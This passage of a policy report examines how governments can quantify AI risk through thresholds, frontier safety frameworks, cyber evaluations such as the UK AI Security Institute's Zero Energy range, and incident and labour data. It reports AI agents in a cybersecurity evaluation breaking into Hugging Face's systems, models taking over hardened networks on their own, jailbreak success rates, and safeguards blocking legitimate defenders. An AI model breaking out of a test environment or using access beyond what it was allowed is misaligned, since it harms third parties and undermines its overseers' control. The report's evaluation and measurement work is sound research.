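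A commenter on SaferAI's post objected to the chain itself. Experts might agree on every narrow question and still reject the total, because the organisers chose the chain and may have left out what matters most, such as many attackers taking up a profitable method or governments intervening once losses mount. The commenter would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar in mid-2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked for forecasts of financial losses from cybercrime, among other harms, and for many questions it specified how fast AI would progress.

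SaferAI explains in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that its experts found narrow questions easier to answer, and that people who disagree about a total may be imagining different attacks. It concedes that combining the narrow answers may lose whatever accuracy they gained, and it hopes to use both this method and direct estimates of the total, which would be a useful check. If the chain of narrow estimates gave $20 million and the same experts, asked directly, said $500 million, either the chain would lack something important or the experts would be counting attacks it was never meant to cover.

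Neither objection is a good reason to go back to verbal ratings. An official who calls a risk "moderate" and lets a model go on sale has also made assumptions about how many people will misuse it, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do, but hasn't written them down, so nobody can correct them. In SaferAI's pilot, both groups could have signed a statement that AI would "meaningfully assist" attackers without anyone noticing that one group meant 38% and the other more than 70%.

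SaferAI points to nuclear power as a precedent. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and in 1979 the commission rejected some of the findings. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic ones regulators had worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such minor failures. The comparison has limits, because criminals change their behaviour when defences improve, unlike valves and pumps. SaferAI also hasn't yet checked its models against real incidents.

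How much precision a government needs depends on the decision. In the example with 16 combinations, suppose a safeguard would halve the losses and cost $500,000 a year. It would be worth buying even in the combination with the lowest losses, where it would prevent $625,000 of damage. If it cost $50 million a year, it would pay for itself only in the worst combination, so the government would first want to know how likely that combination is.

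## At what value should an indicator trigger action?

Once a government decides that a safeguard is worth its cost, it must specify when developers need to have it. It could base the requirement on the computing power used to train a model, the model's score on a test, an estimate of the harm the model will cause, or harm that has already happened. Thresholds closer to the harm are better indicators of danger, but it is possible to tell only later, and with less certainty, that a model has crossed them.

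### Computing power, capability, risk and harm

Before training starts, a developer knows how much computing power a model will need. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations with decimal numbers). The developer then has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model and reduce any systemic risks. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, while a model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text would be just over it.

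This calculation doesn't require running the model or arguing about how hard the testers tried. But computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do. By the same rule, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took more than ten times as many, yet DeepSeek-V3 beat it on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. The Act allows for such cases by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold, and letting a developer above it argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The threshold therefore works as a filter for which developers have to explain themselves. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

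A capability threshold also covers efficient models. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. But each developer chooses its own tiers, so two developers can both comply with very different ones.

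Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts at the University of Oxford, that most developers rely on capability tests because they are fairly simple to run and avoid the uncertainty of estimating harm. They also point out that a model can be weak at most tasks in a field but dangerously good at one that nobody tested, and that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, since a better prompt or better tools might have brought out more.

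A threshold on estimated risk accounts for attackers and safeguards as well as the model, but it is as uncertain as the estimate itself. In SaferAI's pilot, for example, the choice of expert group would have determined whether AI crossed a threshold set at a 50% chance of working malware.

SB 53 sets a number for how severe a catastrophe must be, but not for how likely. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. "Foreseeable and material" could cover a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. Jackson and colleagues note that xAI uses a similar definition, with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion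 in damage, so 70 deaths would meet SB 53's threshold but not xAI's.

A threshold based on realised harm leaves the least room for argument about whether the danger is real. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to secure its infrastructure after AI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a threshold would be useless for a pandemic, because the first event might be the one the government wanted to prevent.

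| Threshold on | When anyone knows | What it misses | What sets it off needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training | Efficient models; improvements after training | Large models without dangerous skills |
| Capability | After testing | Skills that testers failed to bring out | Capable models behind strong safeguards |
| Estimated risk | After weeks of modelling | Routes to harm that the risk model leaves out | Threats that experts overrate |
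| Realised harm | After the damage | Harm that nobody traces to AI | Damage that would have happened anyway |

A sensible regulator would use computing power to decide whom to test, then use the test results to decide whose risk to model.

### Tying a test score to a safeguard

A capability threshold alone doesn't specify how well a safeguard must work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by starting with a risk tolerance, the maximum permitted level of risk, and translating it into pairs of indicators. In each pair, a key risk indicator measures the size of a source of risk, usually through a capability score in the case of AI, and a key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold too.

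In one fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench must keep it at security level 3, so that the risk of causing $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% a year. Level 3 is part of a scale for protecting models against theft and is meant to stop criminal gangs. The best models passed 60% on Cybench in 2025, so this rule would already apply to them.

A pair with a percentage on both sides shows the arithmetic better. Suppose experts estimate the yearly chance of a $500 million attack if everyone could use a model without restriction, and suppose that blocking a given share of misuse removes the same share of the risk. (All the figures are invented.) The safeguards then have to block at least

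1 − (tolerated risk / risk without safeguards)

| Score on the test | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share to block if society tolerates 1% | Share to block if it tolerates 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 4% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 90% | 95% |

If a model scores 60% and its safeguards block 70% of misuse, the remaining risk is 4% × 0.3 = 1.2%, which is too high. The developer can improve the safeguards to block 75%, or hold back development. Campos and colleagues say that a developer that can't reach the required control has to stop development until it can. They add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice developers will more often have to limit the capability.

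The second column of the table is for experts to estimate, and they may be wrong. The 1% and the 0.5% are choices, and no experiment will show which is correct. Campos and colleagues think regulators should make this choice through a democratically legitimate process. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI has no such rule, so each developer sets a tolerance implicitly when it decides its safeguards are good enough.

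It also matters whether the 1% covers each developer or all of them together. If five developers each run a 1% risk a year and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. Caputo and colleagues point out that debate has mostly concerned each company's own procedures, while the public bears the combined risk. A government that tolerates 1% in total would have to divide it among developers, as a city divides a limit on air pollution among its factories.

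Some possible control indicators already exist. OpenAI reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. Entering 91.5% in the table as the share of misuse blocked would be a mistake, because attackers can keep trying. If an attacker tried ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 59%. Campos and colleagues suggest also counting successful tricks per month once a model is in use, which would capture some of the effect of repeated attempts.

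They concede that it is hard, with current methods, to establish what risk a score implies and what safeguard that risk requires. The scheme is still useful with rough numbers, because it forces a developer to say in advance what it will have to do at a higher score.

### What developers have committed to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked how close developers come to this. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from Campos and colleagues, and supported each percentage score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

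All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition, numerical or otherwise. Many commitments also leave the company free to do something else; for example, a developer that says it "may consider" a pause can carry on without breaking its promise.

Everyone who wrote the study worked at SaferAI, and three of them had helped write the framework used for scoring, so a low score partly means that a company manages risk differently from how SaferAI would. The study also grades what the documents contain, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

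Stelling and colleagues' comparison across companies is more useful than the ranking. A developer that adopted the best practices found anywhere in the 12 frameworks would score 54%. It would score 75% on governance (who decides, who checks), against a median of 20%, so companies could improve a great deal there just by copying each other. But it would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the part that contains the thresholds. Part of the reason is probably that nobody yet knows how to do this well, and a regulator that demanded good numerical thresholds tomorrow would get numbers with little basis.

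OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains one of the few numerical thresholds, which covers AI self-improvement. A model counts as "Critical" if it brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Someone with access to the company's records could check this by comparing dates, once the company had defined a generation. But this threshold would trigger late, because by the time a fivefold speed-up has lasted several months, the models that OpenAI wanted to be warned about already exist. The framework calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier but vaguer sign, a "superhuman research scientist" agent.

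Developers can also rewrite their thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific, often with no record of what had changed or why. OpenAI's 2025 version lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that developers who measure themselves against one another can lower their standards together.

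These documents were not written to be legally enforced, but SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes their own thresholds. Jackson and colleagues overstate the law when they describe it as obliging developers to specify measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that violates its framework faces fines of up to $1 million, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to keep the rules vague. To avoid that, the state would have to write some of the thresholds itself.

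### Standard tiers, and the case for imperfect ones

The Oxford proposal would make the tiers common to all developers. Caputo and colleagues define a risk tier as a category of expected harm with its safeguards fixed in advance. They suggest four tiers, which could run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable". The tier would depend on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. In their illustration, society might accept an 85% chance of minor harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance. Developers would classify a model repeatedly, starting before training, and wouldn't deploy it if safeguards couldn't bring it down to an acceptable tier.

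Caputo and colleagues would choose the method according to the risk. They want numerical estimates for cyberattacks, because there are decades of records and small harms will probably appear before large ones. For harms such as damage to public debate, which they think may never be quantifiable, they would write scenarios. The top tier would apply if the full scenario occurred, and a lower tier if only part of it did. They would use capability thresholds only as a last resort. They also want government institutes to supply facts about attackers and defences, which a developer is badly placed to know.

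All of this will take years, while models improve within months. In *AI risk thresholds*, written for the Paris summit of February 2025, the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues for adopting reasonable but imperfect thresholds at once and revising them regularly. CFG would start with a limit on computing power and a few capabilities, such as helping to synthesise biological agents, self-replicating and improving one's own code. Experts could later turn the capability descriptions into test scores. CFG points to radiology and food safety, where regulators set interim limits by expert consensus when they have few experimental data.

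Interim thresholds for AI are only partly comparable to provisional limits on food additives. Those limits can rest on animal tests and a large safety factor, and nothing similar exists for a model that might help to build a weapon. Provisional numbers also tend to stay in place. A model trained with 10^25 operations was near the frontier when the EU negotiated its Act, but that threshold now covers models far behind the frontier. The argument for interim thresholds is strongest when crossing one has mild consequences. If a crude threshold mistakenly triggers a notification and a round of tests, the developer loses some weeks and some money. A ban triggered by the same mistake could keep a useful and harmless model off the market, and the developer would have good grounds to challenge it in court.

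The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, first published in July 2025 by the Chinese organizations Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, sets two thresholds for each risk. Crossing the "yellow line", an early warning, calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Crossing the "red line", which marks an intolerable outcome, calls for suspending deployment or development. A yellow line can be fairly crude, since an error in setting it would do little harm.

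### How a test supported a "Critical" rating

In 2026 a model reached the top of a developer's scale for the first time, when OpenAI rated one "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model gets this rating if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them (zero-day exploits) without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Jackson and colleagues recorded nearly the same wording in January, so OpenAI didn't move the threshold as its model approached it.

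In August, OpenAI announced that on preliminary evidence it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen that benchmark in training, OpenAI built another from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while working on it. Under expert supervision, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. These results bear mainly on the first condition. OpenAI had to judge whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" critical systems, and it was judging its own product.

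Outside evidence on the second condition came in December from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated company network that a model has to take over on its own. The institute had earlier built an easier range, The Last Ones, with a weak route left open on purpose. In April, according to the institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route.

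GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fastest run in its headline, but the median for that model was 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. That uncertainty hardly matters for a threshold based on whether a model *can* do something.

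The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) connects the results to the second condition and fully describes the limits the institute acknowledged. Each phrase of the condition is assessed below.

| Condition | Evidence from Zero Energy | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| "end-to-end" | Takeover in every completed run | A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than intended |
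| "novel strategies" | No planted route; the models tested hypotheses and built their own tools | Whether they would manage it on other networks |
| "hardened targets" | Many standard defences; expert review of the design | No security team watching; no cloud systems or real users |
| "only a high level desired goal" | No human help during the attack | Little |

The setup error weakens the inference most. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would be, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two stages separately. The lack of a security team matters more for estimating harm. A company with security staff on duty would probably stop a model that triggers alarms for 15 hours, but one without them might not.

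The institute had also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. That is the right choice for a key risk indicator, because it measures what someone could do if they stole the model or got round its protections. Judging the public version would instead require a control indicator, such as the refusal rate.

Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access. Thesis9 reports the institute's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". Even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

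Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more mixed picture. On challenges using real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the hardest, which Irregular calls Elite. (The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the labels don't order difficulty well for AI.) These results count somewhat against the first condition, which refers to "many" systems and exploits "of all severity levels". But either condition is enough for the rating, and after Zero Energy the case for the second is good, though incomplete.

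### False alarms, missed alarms and safety margins

OpenAI began to treat Astra as possibly Critical when it merely couldn't exclude it. That looks overcautious until one compares the two ways of being wrong. A false alarm occurs when a harmless model crosses the threshold, and a missed alarm when a dangerous one stays below it. Suppose that delaying a harmless model costs $10 million and that releasing a dangerous one without extra safeguards causes $500 million in damage. (These figures are invented too.) If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, delay is the cheaper choice when

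p × 500 > (1 − p) × 10

which is true for any p above about 2%. If delay cost $100 million instead, the developer should wait only when p was above about 17%. So a government can't fix the level of proof it needs without deciding how bad each mistake would be.

A safety margin builds caution into the threshold by setting it below the danger point. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 60% on some test, and measured scores are typically off by five points in either direction. If the government sets the trigger at 60%, it will miss half of the models that are exactly at the danger point. Setting the trigger two typical errors lower, at 50%, reduces that share to about one in 40.

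Models also improve between tests. The top score on CyberGym rose by about 60 points in a year, or five points a month. If evaluators test every three months, a model just below the trigger could gain 15 points before the next test, so the trigger has to drop to 35%. Every model with a true score between 35% and 60% then sets off an alarm early. Monthly tests would allow a trigger of 45%, and a more precise test would allow a still higher one. A government or developer that spends more on measurement can therefore place fewer restrictions on harmless models. The EU's Code calls for such margins to allow for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that work less well than expected.

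Safeguards also produce false alarms. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense. If a hospital's security staff can't get help with a flaw, the safeguard has made the hospital less safe, and a risk estimate that counts only attackers leaves out that harm. Caputo and colleagues want regulators to weigh benefits such as help for defenders against the risks, but find that nobody can yet measure them well enough.

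Scientists can work out how often a test errs, and in which direction, but it is a political question how many delayed repairs are worth accepting to prevent one attack. The delays and the attacks also harm different people. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments could survey those affected, or infer how much risk people accept from the choices they already make. For now, the companies decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI decided in September that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The AI Security Institute could test the first decision in a simulated network but not the second, because OpenAI gave no figure for how much risk remained or how much it would accept.

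## What do incident counts and other data gathered after release show?

The Zero Energy network that GPT-6.2 Astra took over was a simulation, so no real company lost anything. Tests like this show what a model could do, but governments also want to know what AI has already done to companies, patients, students and job seekers. For that they need data gathered after release, such as reports of harm, records of attacks, employment statistics and developers' logs of how people use their systems.

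### How the OECD counts incidents

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) gathers its records from the news. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

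The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software turns news articles into records of incidents and hazards. The company Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the majority label. For example, if two of an event's three articles are classified as hazards, the event is too. Another model writes a summary, compares it with the ten most similar records and determines whether to merge them. Articles that appear more than four days after the event are likely to become a separate record.

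Qiao and colleagues give the totals as about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. That is roughly 7 a day, then 13, then 19. (The OECD's own description gives the average as 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.)

The records include the Zero Energy test. On 1 December 2026 the software combined it with real attacks on Canadian government networks in a single record, labelled an incident. The software also created a separate record for the Canadian attack, which lists 4,600 people and organisations as affected. It counted a fake photo of two South Korean actors on a date as another incident that day. The day's hazards included a plan to put an AI data centre into orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's warning about asset prices.

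### Why more reports need not mean more harm

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the number of reports depends on how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and how much of the harm anyone reports:

reports = uses × harm per use × share of harm reported

Suppose that AI use triples, harm per use halves, and journalists report twice as large a share of the harm. Reports then triple (3 × 0.5 × 2), but actual harm rises by only 50%.

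Most harm from AI is probably never recorded in an incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, write it down and tell somebody who makes it public. The people who run the database then have to find the story, and it has to fit their definition of an incident. If 70% of cases (an invented figure) passed each of these six steps, about 12% would reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a shocking answer from an American chatbot, which gets recorded easily, with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim of the model can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and someone eventually replaces it without anyone having identified the problem.

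Journalists also write more about AI than they used to. The OECD says on the monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation by the monitor's developers, found the share stable. Either result is a reason to doubt that AI became 70% more harmful in 2025, as the raw count might suggest. But the share doesn't measure the rate of harm, because it would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

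Some of the growth may come from the OECD's switch in November 2024 from older machine-learning techniques to language models. It has been relabelling earlier records to match. Duplicates also inflate the totals. In early October 2026 the OECD had two records, a day apart, for what appears to be one deepfake (a realistic AI-made fake) of an Indian actress, and three overlapping records for a wave of attacks on South Korean banks and lenders.

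According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), repositories with different definitions may capture different types of events. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from volunteers, counts near misses as incidents, but most of them would be hazards under the OECD's definitions. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the database with the OECD's AIM, it had 1,460 incidents, while AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

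### From a count to a rate

To turn a count into a rate, a government needs a definition of an incident that stays the same from year to year, a measure of exposure (how many opportunities for harm there were) and some idea of how many cases go unreported. Self-driving cars come closest to meeting these conditions. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes the distance its cars have driven, which reached 100 million miles by July 2025 and more than 200 million by February 2026. If Waymo's crash total also doubled between those dates, its crash rate per mile stayed about the same.

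The calculation for chatbots is much rougher. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support over them. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users each week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to their estimate of weekly US chatbot users, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's tests of its own models to estimate the share of bad responses, at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

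| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching records in AIM | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Separate individual cases in those records | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

An official who looked only at AIM would have seen an almost tenfold increase. On these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by about two thirds, while the chance of getting one fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination of growing exposure and falling harm per use "mitigating". They would call it "escalating" if both had risen. The number of victims can still rise every year during a "mitigating" trend, as it probably did here.

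The improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's tests, which used "challenging" conversations that may go wrong more often than ordinary ones. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. That is doubtful for services such as Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters that tend to agree with them. These services are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. After allowing roughly for such errors, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that the trend is "mitigating", a 10% chance that it is "escalating" and a 32% chance that it is too unclear to classify. They couldn't classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and victims rarely report failed attempts.

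Epidemiologists sometimes estimate unreported cases by comparing two lists. For example, if one database has 40 cases, another has 60, and 24 appear in both, the second contains 60% of the cases in the first. If the two are independent, the second should also contain about 60% of all cases, which puts the total at about 100. The databases together contain 76, so about 24 cases are missing from both. For AI incidents, this method would underestimate the total because the main databases both depend on the news, so they tend to include the same widely reported cases and miss the same unreported ones.

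### What companies have to report

Direct reports from developers, users and victims could fill some of these gaps. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out a standard reporting form for the OECD. They collected 88 possible items from four existing systems and kept 29. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the systems, and the other 19 added information missing from those ten.

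Perset and colleagues make only seven items mandatory in an incident report: a title, a description, how AI was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional, so a report can meet the requirements without showing which year it belongs to. The amount of harm and the breadth of deployment are also optional. Reporters choose the breadth from categories that range from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries, and these are too broad to calculate a rate from. Countries may make more items mandatory, and a government that wants to follow trends should require at least the date, the country, the version of the system and the number of people affected.

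Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025. The European Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents to national authorities. The Commission had expected this duty to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education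 and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 73 isn't among the exceptions in the amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, so it seems to have applied formally since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply yet, so providers probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027.

After that, providers will have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from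 2027, cover only a few frontier developers and the most serious events, and don't require publication either. The public may therefore still depend on newspapers for a count of incidents even in 2028.

When reporting becomes compulsory, the number of reports will jump, whether or not AI becomes more harmful. Statisticians should start a new series at that point instead of extending an old one.

### Software flaws: a count and a share

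Publicly known software flaws get standard identification numbers, so duplicates are less of a problem than with news stories. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

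The number of recorded software flaws is a poor measure of danger on its own, because attackers are known to have used only about 14 of every 1,000. A flaw also counts the same whether criminals found it or the software's own developers found and fixed it. Mozilla made Firefox safer by using AI to fix hundreds of flaws, but each one it disclosed as a new vulnerability raised the count.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit is unchanged, defenders have to deal with twice as many exploited flaws as in 2025, because the total has grown. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws include about 1,400 exploited ones, while the 2025 total of under 50,000 would include fewer than 700. The share for 2026 may also still rise, because attackers have had less time to exploit the flaws recorded this autumn.

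A security agency would learn more from the number of exploited flaws and how long they take to fix. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The number of reports that companies receive is a worse indicator than the number of recorded flaws. According to an AIM record, Google suspended a programme in October that pays people for finding flaws in open-source software because AI-written reports, many of them false, had overwhelmed it.

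### Young workers in four countries

Employment statistics have fixed definitions and cover far more people than incident databases do, but they don't show what caused a change. Studies of AI and young workers have used different methods to try to find the cause.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This doesn't mean that 19% of those jobs disappeared, because the gap would be the same if employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 90 while employment in other jobs rose from 100 to 111. In an earlier version of the research, they used records from a large payroll company and compared workers within the same firm. That rules out causes that affect a whole firm equally, such as falling sales, but not causes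 that affect junior programmers everywhere, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology.

Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI whether they used chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found effects close to zero on both. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

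| | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs | Employment | 19% gap |
| Denmark | Workers and workplaces that do and don't use chatbots | Pay and hours | Close to zero |
| France | More and less exposed occupations | Permanent hiring; headcount | Larger fall in hiring; no clear fall in headcount |

These results can all be correct. Imagine an occupation with 1,000 workers in which 100 leave and 100 join each year. If hiring drops by 20%, graduates have a fifth fewer openings, but headcount falls by only 2% after a year, to 980, which is easy to miss. A comparison of people who already have jobs could leave out those graduates entirely. Stronger job protection could also make French employers cut hiring before they cut staff. To separate the effects of national institutions from those of study design, researchers would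 have to repeat one design in every country, with the same ages, list of exposed jobs and measure.

Even then the cause would be uncertain. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when interest rates were rising in many countries and employers had other reasons to hire less. Qiao and colleagues cite a Bank of Korea study that found South Korea lost 285,000 jobs among people aged 15 to 29 between June 2022 and June 2026, 268,000 of them in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment of people in their fifties rose in the same industries. AI replacing beginners could explain this pattern, but so could a general shift by employers towards experienced staff, and the country also has fewer young people than it did in 2022. The study could not separate AI's effect from other influences.

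### What developers know about use

Developers could supply the missing exposure figures, because their logs record how many people use a system, what they use it for, and how it responds. For example, with about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, OpenAI's 0.15% would be more than a million people a week, far more than any incident database could record. Developers could also use logs to measure how often they block requests for help with fraud, or to check whether accountants have begun to hand over whole tasks instead of asking questions.

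Only the companies hold these data, and they decide what to publish. By May 2026, Google had not released a figure comparable to OpenAI's. Nobody has complete logs for models that people download and run on their own computers. Surveys cover more services, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. One survey found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in 2025, twice as many as the year before. It couldn't show whether the answers were good.

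The most useful logs are also the most private. If OpenAI published its figure by town, 0.15% of a town's 2,000 weekly users would be three people, and neighbours might be able to guess who they are. A rule against publishing counts below 100 would prevent this, but each area in the table would then need about 67,000 weekly users, and more if the table also separated teenagers from adults. Even a national total requires software to read people's conversations, and some users might stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew. It would be reasonable for companies to do the counting on their own computers, using a statistics office's definition, and release only the totals, while auditors check a sample.

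### Early warnings and confirmed harm

Some indicators can warn a government before harm occurs, while others confirm harm afterwards. The same report can do both. For example, a report of a death confirms that harm occurred and also warns of the risk to other users of the same system. For most risks, a government can collect both kinds of indicator and check whether the early ones predict the later ones.

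| Risk | Early warning | Confirmation of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | Attempts that banks block | Money that victims lose |
| Cyberattacks | Test results; unfixed flaws | Exploited flaws; stolen data |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Share of bad responses | Injuries and deaths that investigators link to a chatbot |
| Loss of entry-level jobs | Fewer permanent hires | Lasting fall in youth employment, with other causes excluded |
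| Biological attack with AI | Laboratory trials; blocked requests | None so far |
| Loss of control | Unauthorised actions by AI agents | None so far |

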